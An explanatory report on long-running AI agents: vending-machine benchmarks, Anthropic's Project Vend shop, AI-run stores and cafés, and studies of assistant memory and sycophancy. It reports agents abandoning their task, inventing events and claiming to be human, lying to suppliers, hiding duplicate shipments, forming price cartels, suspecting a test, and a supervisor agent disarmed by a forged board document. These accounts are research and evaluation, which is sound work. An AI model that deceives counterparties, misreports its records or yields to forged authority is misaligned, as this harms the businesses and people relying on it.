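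A list of rules also would not undo unsuitable purchases that the agent had already made. The hand-off has to record those purchases, like other mistakes with lasting effects, unless a tool shows them.

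## Agents that run a vending business

In the simulated trading firm, the pressure came from scripted emails. An agent that runs a real shop deals with customers who make up their own arguments, and its task has no final step, because a shop has to make money every month. Most of the evidence on such agents comes from Anthropic and from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems. Its founders started with a simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), to test whether a model that handles each small job well also stays coherent over a long run.

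### The simulated business

The agent starts with $500 and a twelve-slot vending machine, and pays a fee of $2 a day. It searches the web for wholesalers, orders by email and waits a few days for delivery. A second agent, standing in for a human worker, moves products from storage to the machine, sets prices and collects cash. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using real information about the wholesalers. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

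The simulation uses a formula to calculate what customers buy. For each product, GPT-4o chooses a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to price. The simulation then adjusts for the season, the weather and the variety on offer. Suppose a drink costs the agent $1.95 and has a reference price of $2.50, base sales of 8 a day and an elasticity of −1.5. At $3.00, 20% above the reference price, sales fall by 30% to 5.6 a day, but daily profit rises from $4.40 to $5.88. The agent has to change the price and track the results to discover this.

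The score is the agent's net worth at the end of the run: its cash, the cash still in the machine and its unsold stock at wholesale prices. The agent starts with $500, so a lower score means a loss. An agent that does nothing loses $2 a day.

The model sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, so the agent has three memory stores that it can read, write to and delete from. They are a scratchpad, a key-value store whose entries have labels such as a supplier's name, and a store that the agent searches by similarity of meaning, as in Smallville.

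### Five runs of the same model

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. The table shows some of the results. The last two columns give the average simulated day on which the agent stopped selling and the average day on which its visible history reached the 30,000-token cap.

| Model | Average net worth | Worst run | Units sold, worst run | Sales stop (day) | History full (day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
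| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 | 86 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 65 | 71 | 57 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 0 | 8 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 | 65 | 50 |

One person who tried the task for five hours reached a net worth of $844. Sonnet beat that on average, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, compared with four of five for o3-mini. If those rates were the models' true chances, Sonnet would make a profit in three runs in a row 22% of the time, and o3-mini 51% of the time.

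In Sonnet's best run, the agent tracked each product's remaining stock and average daily sales, and worked out that it sold more at weekends. In Sonnet's worst run, with the same instructions and memory tools, the agent sold nothing.

### How the runs broke down

Most breakdowns began when the agent tried to stock the machine before the goods had arrived. A wholesaler's confirmation gave an expected delivery date, and the agent told its helper to stock the machine that morning. The goods often arrived later in the day, so the helper reported an error. The agent could have solved the problem by checking again later.

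In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent searched for a support team that didn't exist and announced that the business had closed. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, the agent emailed the FBI to report a financial crime. Whenever the agent stopped using tools, the harness sent it a message telling it to continue its mission. The agent replied that the business was dead and did no further work in the remaining 700 or so messages.

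Other models failed differently. In its worst run, o3-mini began typing tool names as ordinary text instead of calling the tools, and kept doing so for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it had about half its money left. Haiku checked the storeroom only once, before its goods arrived, so it demanded $30,926.50 from a supplier that had delivered.

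Coding agents also stop early, but usually with a half-finished product that they describe as complete. The vending agents gave up because they had misjudged the state of the business, and a reminder of the goal doesn't correct that kind of error. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash did recover, more than 800 messages after declaring that its business had failed. It noticed that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to stock the machine, then restocked and made some sales.

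### Whether the memory cap was to blame

Backlund and Petersson conclude that the breakdowns don't stem from memory limits. Across nine models, they found a correlation of only 0.167 between the day the history filled up and the day sales stopped. Sonnet, for example, kept selling for an average of 51 days after its history filled up, while Haiku stopped 24 days before.

That correlation depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and filled its history on day 111. Without that model, the published figures give a correlation of 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst scores are identical, which suggests that its figures come from a single run. Even a high correlation wouldn't prove that a full history causes breakdowns, because a model that uses many messages per simulated day would tend to both fill its history and stop selling earlier.

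The researchers also argue that if long inputs caused the decline, performance should fall while the visible history is still growing. This argument doesn't rule out lost information, because a model can start losing information only once the history is full, and seven of the nine models stopped selling after that point. The transcripts are better evidence against a memory problem. Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 days, so the misread delivery date was probably still in its context.

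Backlund and Petersson tested memory size directly by capping the history GPT-4o mini could see at 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens. The agents that could see more history did worse. All the agents used the memory tools about equally often, although an agent with less history needs notes more. The test covered one weak model with five runs per setting, and the results varied a great deal.

The experiment did not include an agent without memory tools, so it can't show whether notes helped. Sonnet wrote long daily summaries to its scratchpad and never read them. The human player saved only what would be needed later, such as suppliers' email addresses and account numbers. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing the summaries may still have helped Sonnet the way reasoning in text does.

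### The revised benchmark

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is harder. Suppliers may overcharge, swap goods or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. The agent runs the machine for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and its score is its bank balance at the end. Andon Labs also added better tools for notes and reminders.

GPT-6 Astra led the table in September 2026 with an average of $15,515 and a spread of about $1,074. Andon Labs reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of the decline that ended most runs in 2025. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's average.

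Every model in the new benchmark gets the same tools, so the large gaps in their results come from the models. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Grok 4.3 finished with $35 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537. The improvement since 2025 is harder to explain because the models, memory tools, scoring and task all changed.

Newer models do not always score higher. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the $11,182 Opus 5 made, and Claude Fable 5.1 made $5,422. In his talk *Vending-Bench* (2026), Petersson connects an earlier drop, with Opus 4.8, to Anthropic's statement that it had removed a part of the training meant to develop business skills.

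A low score can also have little to do with coherence. According to an Andon Labs post relayed by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, which ranked 12th, recalled details from the original paper and suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were part of a test. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and bargained weakly. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer simulation with several vending sites, makes the general point that it is hard to tell from a final balance why an agent succeeded or failed.

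### A shop in Anthropic's office

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs set up a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the nickname Claudius. The system prompt, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, included instructions to make a profit and a warning that the agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The full history would not fit in the context window, so the agent had tools for saving notes, such as balances and expected cash flow. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who messaged it on Slack.

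Anthropic reports that the shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, but the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It priced tungsten cubes below what it had paid because it quoted prices without researching them. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

The agent came closest to breaking a commitment over discounts. Employees talked it into issuing numerous discount codes and giving some items away. One of them asked why it offered a 25% employee discount when 99% of its customers were employees. The agent agreed that this was a good point and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic doesn't mention whether the plan was in the agent's notes, so it isn't clear whether the agent lost track of the plan, the only case in which a better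 notepad would help, or gave in to the next request.

On 31 March, the agent described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real Andon Labs employee corrected it, the agent threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes, and the agent then sent many emails to Anthropic's security team.

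The agent's notes then described a meeting with the security team that never took place, in which it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it to think it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. It gave staff this explanation and went back to normal work. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how it ended. The agent stopped claiming to be a person, but it did so with the help of a false entry in its notes rather than by correcting them. The notes still contained an invented event, recorded as fact, that could mislead any later step that used them.

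### Records, procedures and a supervisor

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase with newer models and several additions to the harness. The shop opened machines in New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

| Change | What Anthropic reported | Why its effect is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, later Sonnet 4.5 | Better sourcing, pricing and completion of sales | New tools and instructions came in the same phase |
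| Software for customer, supplier and order records | Business became steadier, then improved | No separate result |
| Purchase cost always visible | Meant to prevent sales at a loss | No separate result |
| Required check of price and delivery time | Higher prices, longer waits, more realistic promises | The check relied on new research tools |
| Supervising agent, "Seymour Cash" | Discounts down about 80%, free items halved | Prompts improved, and staff tired of asking |

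Anthropic lists requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times among the changes with the most impact. In the first phase, the agent answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery time. In the second, its instructions required it to look up both before answering. This could plausibly fix the problem, because the agent does the check when it makes the decision and gets information from outside the model. The plan to stop offering discounts had neither advantage. But the check was still only an instruction, and Anthropic did not compare the same model with and without it.

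The evidence that the supervisor helped is much weaker. Seymour Cash set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. It denied over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. If the shop had been giving 100 discounts worth $5 each and 10 refunds worth $20 each, they would have totaled $700. Cutting discounts by 80% and tripling refunds would leave that total unchanged (20 × $5 + 30 × $20 = $700). Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money in spite of the supervisor.

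Both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many blind spots. They sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence", though firmer prompts reduced this. An agent named Clothius, which designed and ordered custom clothing, did better. Anthropic credits the clear division of work.

We can't separate the effects of better models from those of better procedures in this record. Anthropic changed the set-up throughout and doesn't clearly separate the phases, and the employees who were the customers grew bored with asking for deals. Petersson adds only that Andon Labs' vending machines struggled at first and became workable about six months later. Andon Labs had reported in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened.

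### Where the procedures ran out

The required check applied to product requests, but employees found other weaknesses, and people had to step in each time. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to agree until another employee mentioned a 1958 US law that bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to employ anyone. During a vote on the supervisor's name, an employee persuaded Claudius without evidence that his whole department had voted one way, and Claudius then announced that a staff member named Mihir was the real chief executive.

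Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test both set-ups. According to Futurism, the business started with $1,000, and the agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish. The supervisor failed too. According to a passage of the newspaper's story quoted on the forum Hacker News, someone produced an official-looking document in which the company's board suspended the supervisor's powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to the supervisor, which accepted it after some discussion, and everything in the machine was free again.

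The supervisor failed partly because it learned about the board's supposed decision from the agent it was supervising, and neither agent had a trusted source to check. A program that accepted changes of authority only from a verified account would have stopped the trick regardless of which model was running. Anthropic had used that kind of limit for purchases by giving Claudius no access to a payment interface, so it had to go through a human.

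Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training models to be helpful, which leads them to treat customers as friends. The same explanation fits Isabella's agreeableness in Smallville. If this is right, an agent can have access to its goal and a record of its costs and still give its stock away.

### Shops and cafés in 2026

Andon Labs has since tried larger businesses. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent named Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the agent $100,000 and a credit card. The founders wanted to find out what the agent could not handle, and did not expect the shop to make much money. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026).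 Luna hired two people but forgot to schedule anyone for opening day, then got one of them to come in at the last minute.

The published results are poor. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, gives an early loss of about $13,000 and an estimate by Luna, the agent, that the shop needs about $500 a day to break even. Rent takes about half of that. Barmann's *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (2026) reports that the agent decided to fire an employee in August. A month later, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local reporter's account of a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. Because the agent also chose what to sell, these losses may reflect bad judgement from the start rather than drift.

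An AI-run café in Stockholm followed a similar course. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described its first two weeks, when press coverage brought in customers. By early June the café had lost nearly $6,000 before fixed costs, according to a slide from Petersson's talk published by AI Engineer. Andon Labs then replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.5, which appeared to do better. Petersson doesn't treat this as a controlled comparison, because Gemini had managed the unusual launch period.

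Gemini agreed to a customer's request for a 99% discount. GPT-5.5 was much harder to manipulate, but it also refused a free item to someone who offered to promote the café to a claimed 17,000 followers, a deal Petersson thought might have been worth accepting. This is the best sign in these trials that changing the model can make an agent harder to manipulate, but the evidence is only a few anecdotes.

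GPT-5.5 also misread its own records. When the team asked it to justify the café's opening hours, it answered that they were ideal because no sales took place outside them, but the café had never been open at other times. The sales data were accurate, so checking them against the till would not have exposed the mistake.

### Promises to suppliers and rivals

Later benchmarks also show how well agents in the simulated business keep their promises to others. In a version with competing machines, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Customers gain when such an agreement fails, so it is more worrying that GPT-6 Sol sold stock it had promised to withdraw and kept goods it had never paid for.

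Claude Opus 5.5 considered price-fixing about thirty times in its reasoning and rejected it each time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its competitive games. But Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers. In one run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous supplier's prices.

Grok 4.7 wrote a rule into its notes to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. The notes worked as a memory aid should, turning a single decision into a standing policy. An aid that made the agent follow its notes more closely would also have made it hide duplicate shipments more consistently.

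To run better experiments on real deployments, Petersson proposes copying an agent's history from a live business and continuing from that point in simulation as many times as needed. His team did this with an agent-run radio station that received a request for a song associated with Nazi marches. In 25 trials per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. Researchers could use the same method on the shop, for example by showing the forged board document to one model with and without a rule for verifying changes of authority. That would separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of the model, which Project Vend could not do.

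## Assistants that remember users across sessions

The vending agents dealt with many customers, but a personal assistant may work for one person for months. Its consistency depends on both remembering what the user wants and keeping to what it has said itself. Suppose a user likes short answers, and on Monday the assistant tells her that a supplement she takes doesn't work and promises to compare two insurance policies by Friday. If on Friday it gives her a short answer recommending the supplement and has no record of the promise, it has followed her preference but contradicted its own advice and lost track of its promise. Researchers have studied memory for the user's wishes much more closely than consistency with the assistant's own statements.

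Two benchmarks from 2024, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, tested whether a system could answer questions about earlier conversations. In March 2026, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (*Recalling Too Well*) ran a version of LoCoMo with ten answer options per question. The memory tool Mem0 and three modified versions of it scored between 72.6% and 75.7%. Such scores mostly measure how well a system retrieves relevant evidence. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (*MemSyco-Bench*, 2026) examined results on LoCoMo, LongMemEval and two newer benchmarks. In 47% to 66% of all cases, the system failed to retrieve the evidence it needed and answered incorrectly.

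### A memory of how the user likes to work

In *MultiSessionCollab*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether remembering a user makes later work easier. A language model plays a user who needs help with a problem and has three preferences, such as wanting key takeaways at the end of a reply. The user keeps a draft answer that the assistant can't see, and improves it only when a reply is both helpful and in the preferred style. Otherwise the user spends the turn correcting the assistant. A session ends when the user is satisfied or after ten exchanges.

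The assistant's memory works in three steps:

1. After each session, the model writes a reflection on which preferences came up, when they apply and what satisfied them. It then updates its memory with the reflection.
2. At the start of the next session, the harness puts the whole memory in the system prompt.
3. On every turn, another model call picks out the parts of the memory that bear on the conversation and shows them to the assistant again.

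Unlike Khanal's scratchpad, this memory holds information that the assistant can't read anywhere else.

Each of 100 simulated users worked through 20 sessions on each of five sets of problems in mathematics, logic, medicine and general knowledge, for a total of 10,000 sessions per assistant. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Memory | Problems solved | Corrections by the user per session | Turns per session, both sides |
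|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 2.98 | 16.0 |
| Mem0 | 43.3% | 2.19 | 15.1 |
| Reflections on preferences | 46.4% | 1.96 | 14.5 |

Mehri and colleagues say that Mem0 tends to store facts from earlier answers, while their reflections record how to deal with the user. Even so, Mem0 reduced corrections by about three quarters as much as the reflections did. With either memory, the user still had to correct the assistant about twice per session.

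The benefit of memory depended on the quality of the reflections. Qwen-2.5-7B solved 36.2% of problems without memory and 35.2% with it. The researchers then trained it to write better reflections, rewarding it for covering every correction the user had made without inventing any. After that it solved 39.6%.

These simulated users never change their preferences, and they are stricter than real users, who can learn from a useful reply even when its style is wrong. So the researchers also studied 19 people, who each worked for three sessions with an assistant that had memory and one that did not. Some only coded, and others did a mixture of writing, mathematics and coding. The participants adopted a set of preferences for the study and held the assistants to them. The table gives the median number of turns.

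| Tasks and assistant | First session | Third session |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, with memory | 8 | 6 |
| Coding, without memory | 8 | 10 |
| Mixed, with memory | 6 | 4 |
| Mixed, without memory | 8 | 8 |

By the third session, conversations with memory were four turns shorter than those without it in both settings. On the mixed tasks, they were already two turns shorter in the first session, when the memory was still empty. On the coding tasks, half of the gap arose because conversations without memory got longer. With 19 people split between the two settings, the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

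Participants found the assistant with memory more personal and better at handling vague requests. They also said that personalization worked less well across different kinds of task, and that restating a preference within a session worked better than relying on the stored one. Restating may work better because the user is also telling the assistant that the preference applies now.

### Preferences that users reveal through reactions

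People often don't state their preferences. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied preferences about how an assistant behaves, such as how much it explains, whether it asks before acting and whether it contacts the user unprompted. They built four simulated users from television characters and changed the names so that a model couldn't rely on what it knew about the shows. Each user has 14 preferences for work and 14 for personal life, and some differ between the two.

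The assistant went through 99 sessions with each user, covering four simulated months. The user showed preferences only by reacting to what the assistant did. In five sessions, something went wrong and the user changed a preference as a result. The researchers then tested the assistant in short sessions where it had to choose a setting for each preference, three times over. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, averaged over four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

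| Memory | All preferences | Correct for both work and personal life, where they differ | Correct both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 21.8 | 11.2 |
| Search over past messages | 49.9 | 20.8 | 15.0 |
| Mem0 | 50.0 | 22.2 | 14.2 |
| MemOS | 50.0 | 19.9 | 10.8 |
| Notes file, read in full | 59.2 | 14.4 | 25.4 |
| Told the correct setting | 99.0 | 99.5 | 98.3 |

Random guessing would get 45.2% of all preferences right, and both halves of a pair right roughly 20% of the time (0.452²). By that standard, three of the four memory systems were hardly better than no memory, and the notes file followed changes only slightly better than guessing would.

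The three weak systems search their stores for text similar to the user's latest message. In a sample of 334 test sessions with these systems, the search found an applicable preference in only 7. The notes file supplied one in 60 of 111 sessions. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder from the assistant, and all four stores contained the objection. The search over past messages returned the reminder but not the objection, Mem0 and MemOS returned other events, and all three assistants chose to keep contacting the user freely. Smallville's retrieval score has the same weakness.

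The notes file avoids this by showing everything, but the assistant can then apply a preference in the wrong setting. In a personal session, one user asked the assistant to handle one task at a time. The assistant then did the same at work, where the user wanted several topics organised together. Such spillover occurred in 26.9% of the pairs that differed between work and personal life.

Assistants also sometimes failed to follow a preference they knew. Li and colleagues told the assistants the correct setting and then rated their behaviour. For five settings, including short replies and hidden reasoning, only 60% of the correct choices led to behaviour that fitted the setting well, compared with 95% for the other 25. One assistant chose to hide its reasoning and then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons. The likely cause is a habit from training, which a line in a memory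 file does not remove. These results come from four simulated users and depend partly on a model's ratings, though a second model checked a sample of them.

### What earlier sessions save the user

A related benchmark, *π-Bench* (2026), measured how much earlier sessions help an assistant with needs that the user leaves out of a request. It has 100 tasks for five simulated professionals, such as a pharmacist and a law trainee, with 20 sessions each. A later task might depend on a file format or naming rule from an earlier one. The proactivity score is the share of unstated needs that the assistant meets or asks about before the user has to explain them. The completeness score is the share of checklist items that the finished work satisfies.

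| Model | Proactivity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1% | 61.6% |

To test how much earlier sessions helped, the researchers took tasks that depended on them and ran those tasks alone. Proactivity fell by an average of 9.5 points, and for GPT-5.4 it fell from 78.5% to 64.9%. Completeness fell by only 2.5 points on average, because the simulated user eventually supplies whatever the assistant has missed. The earlier sessions therefore mainly saved the user from explaining things again. Earlier and later sessions also shared a working folder, so running the tasks alone may have removed useful files as well as remembered conversation.

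### When a stored preference should not guide the answer

All of this assumes that the assistant should apply a preference once it finds it. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether assistants can tell when a stored preference doesn't apply. The two cases in each of its 1,227 test pairs have the same stored preference and request but different circumstances, chosen so that the preference should guide only one of the two answers.

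In one pair of scenarios, the stored preference is for only hand-poured, single-origin coffee, and the user asks what to buy at a market counter. The user has plenty of credit in one version, but only enough for a cup from the self-service urn in the other. When Claude Opus 5 chose from four replies, it picked the hand-poured coffee in the first version and the urn coffee in the second. When it wrote its own answer, it told the user with little credit to skip the urn and buy coffee elsewhere later.

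The table shows results for four of the eight models. "Both right" means the model used the preference where it applied and ignored it where it didn't.

| Model | Both right, choosing a reply | Both right, writing a reply | Preference used in both written replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
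| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

The two tracks use different scoring rules, and the written track excludes replies that offered both options, so the size of the gap between the first two columns means little. The last column is more informative and shows that all eight models used the preference in both written replies at least 71% of the time. A stricter instruction, which distinguished whether a preference is true from whether it applies, lowered that figure for GPT-6 Astra from 71.0% to 54.0%.

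Some of these failures are debatable, since a person who drinks only hand-poured coffee might welcome the advice to skip the urn. In a sample of 200 pairs, two human annotators agreed almost perfectly on when a preference should apply, but a single model judged whether each written answer suited the situation.

People's judgments also suggest that assistants overuse memory. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one that a model wrote with access to their personal memories and one it wrote without them. The share who preferred each answer depended on how strongly the prompt encouraged the model to use the memories.

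| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memory only if it clearly helps | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memory where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memory whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The researchers had selected questions where memory changed the answer substantially, so the figures don't describe everyday use. Participants' choices were also unstable. When they repeated comparisons three days later, they chose the same answer only 68% of the time. Still, automatic judges chose the answers with memory substantially more often than the participants did, which is a reason to distrust personalization scores assigned only by a model.

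### When memory changes the answer to a factual question

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. *PersistBench* (2026) applies the idea to memory. Here, a model fails when a stored belief or personal attribute of the user influences its answer to a question that calls for a neutral, factual one.

In an illustration built around a question from Xiang and colleagues, Marta and Tom each ask the same assistant whether the Great Wall of China is visible from space.

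1. In an earlier chat, Marta mentioned learning at school that people can see the wall from space with the naked eye. The memory system saved this. Tom has never mentioned the subject.
2. The harness searches each user's memories for text related to the question. It finds Marta's sentence and adds it to her prompt, but finds nothing relevant for Tom.
3. The model tells Tom that the wall isn't visible to the naked eye. It tells Marta that it is, as she learned at school.

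Each answer suits the user's profile, but the assistant has taken opposite positions on the same factual question. Marta didn't press it to agree with her, and her question was as neutral as Tom's.

Xiang and colleagues asked models factual questions with and without a misleading memory in their context. The memory lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 56.1% to 40.2% and raised the share of its answers that matched the misleading claim from 24.3% to 52.3%.

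Real memory systems caused similar harm. On another set of factual questions, the same model scored 74.3% without memory and between 56.3% and 63.4% with seven memory systems. It scored 61.7% when given the full text of the earlier conversations, so the harm doesn't come only from how these systems store information.

Bensal and colleagues tested larger models on questions about science, medicine and morality after a simulated conversation in which the user expressed a misconception. They counted how often a model switched to the matching wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any history. On the moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched in 1.6% of cases when it could read the earlier conversation and in 40.2% when it received memories from Mem0. The effect on science and medicine was much smaller. GPT-5.2 switched in 1.1% of cases with the conversation and in 2.6%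 to 3.7% with three memory systems.

They conclude that the main cause is extraction, the step that reduces a conversation to a few short entries, but their figures suggest that labelling matters about as much. The table shows how often the model changed its answers to the moral questions, depending on what text it received and how the prompt presented it.

| Text | Presented as earlier chat | Presented as memories |
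|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | about 6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted entries | 20.0% | 31.2% |

Labelling the full conversation "memories" raised the rate about as much as replacing it with extracted entries did. A model may treat something labelled as a memory as information it should use.

A warning in the prompt that memories may contain opinions or errors lowered the rate with Mem0 from 41.0% to 26.5%. But a general warning can also suppress useful memories. In Xiang's tests, a similar instruction lowered scores by 13 to 21 points on tasks that needed personalization.

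### Whether an assistant keeps its own word

None of these studies directly tests whether an assistant keeps its own opinions, refusals or promises from one session to the next, with and without memory. The closest evidence comes from Bensal and colleagues, who varied the earlier conversation. In some versions the assistant supported the user's mistaken moral view, in others it objected, and in others it objected and the user accepted the correction. The table shows how often the model later sided with the mistaken view.

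| Earlier conversation | Full chat | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant supported the user | 15.5% | 43.7% | 43.7% | 24.8% |
| Assistant objected, user held firm | 5.3% | 42.1% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| Assistant objected, user accepted | 0.9% | 6.9% | 5.8% | 6.3% |

In the middle row, an assistant that sides with the user contradicts its own earlier objection. With Mem0 this happened in 42.1% of cases, almost as often as when the assistant had agreed with the user all along. Mem0 mainly stores what the user says, so it carried the user's opinion into the next session without the assistant's objection. Zep's entries seem to keep some of what the assistant said.

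An assistant with no memory would have contradicted itself less. The test covers only questions that the model answers correctly without any history, and when GPT-5.2 answered them again without history, it switched to the mistaken view about 1% of the time. The model learned the correct view in training, so that view doesn't need to be stored, and the memory system added only the argument against it. However, a separate model instance, following a script about how to behave, wrote the assistant's side of the earlier conversation, so the tested model was not strictly contradicting its own words.

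The researchers also made Mem0 process the assistant's messages along with the user's. This cut the rate on the moral questions from 41.0% to 20.3%. But the stored entries typically combined the misconception and the correction into one conflicted view attributed to the user. The next session would then contain the correction without any sign that the assistant had made it.

That loss of attribution would do more harm when the assistant has made a promise. If the assistant says that it will compare two insurance policies by Friday, and the memory system records that the user plans to compare them, nobody makes the comparison. Unlike a general opinion, a promise isn't learned in training, so the assistant can keep it in a later session only if something outside the model records it correctly.

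An assistant may refuse a request because of its training or because of something the user said. If the refusal comes from training, the assistant will probably refuse again next week. But an assistant might decline to draft a letter because the user mentioned that the letter was meant to deceive a relative. If the memory system drops that remark, the same request looks harmless in the next session.

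Xiang and colleagues tested whether assistants stand by an answer within a session by asking "Are you sure?" after they answered. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores fell by an average of 26.9 points when it had the full earlier dialogue and by 9.9 to 27.7 points with three memory systems. They interpret this as memory reinforcing bad answers. But all these averages come from assistants with access to past conversations, so the model might have abandoned its answers just as often without that access.

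A direct test would have an assistant state an opinion, refuse a request and make a promise in one session. The test would then bring up each of these in a later session, with memory on and off. It would also need users who push back, because repeating a question shows little if the model would give the same opinion without memory.

### Updating a preference and contradicting one

An assistant that changes its behavior because the user changed her mind has updated correctly, though it may look inconsistent. For example, it might send messages without asking in March but require confirmation in May, because in April it sent a message too early and the user decided she wanted to be asked. Li and colleagues write a preference as p with four labels: the user, the context, the kind of conduct and the time. Two different values conflict only if all four labels match. Short replies at work are therefore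 compatible with long ones at home, and short replies in March with long ones in May.

A memory system that drops the context or time of a preference makes compatible preferences look contradictory. In one set of Xiang's tests, the user had changed a preference, and the assistant had to follow the new one. With the memory system A-Mem, the small model Qwen3-8B received both the old and new versions in 98.6% of cases but answered only 24% of those correctly. With Mem0, it was right 53% of the time when it saw only the new version and 26% when it saw both. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 77.7% of the time with the full dialogue but only 56.9% with Mem0. Extracting entries from a conversation can lose the order in which the statements were made.

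To follow a change in a user's preferences, an assistant must also depart from its defaults. A model that always makes the same choice can't be right both before and after the change, which is why assistants without memory did worse than random guessing in the test with simulated users. The assistant with a notes file did better because it could read the user's complaint, but it still failed in about three quarters of cases.

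An assistant can also have good reasons to change its view. If new evidence supports the supplement, the assistant can recommend it on Friday, but it should say that its advice has changed and why. The user's circumstances can justify a change too, for example if she develops a deficiency that the supplement treats. Her belief that the supplement works is not a reason for the assistant to say that it does, whether she repeats the belief on Friday or the memory system retrieves it.
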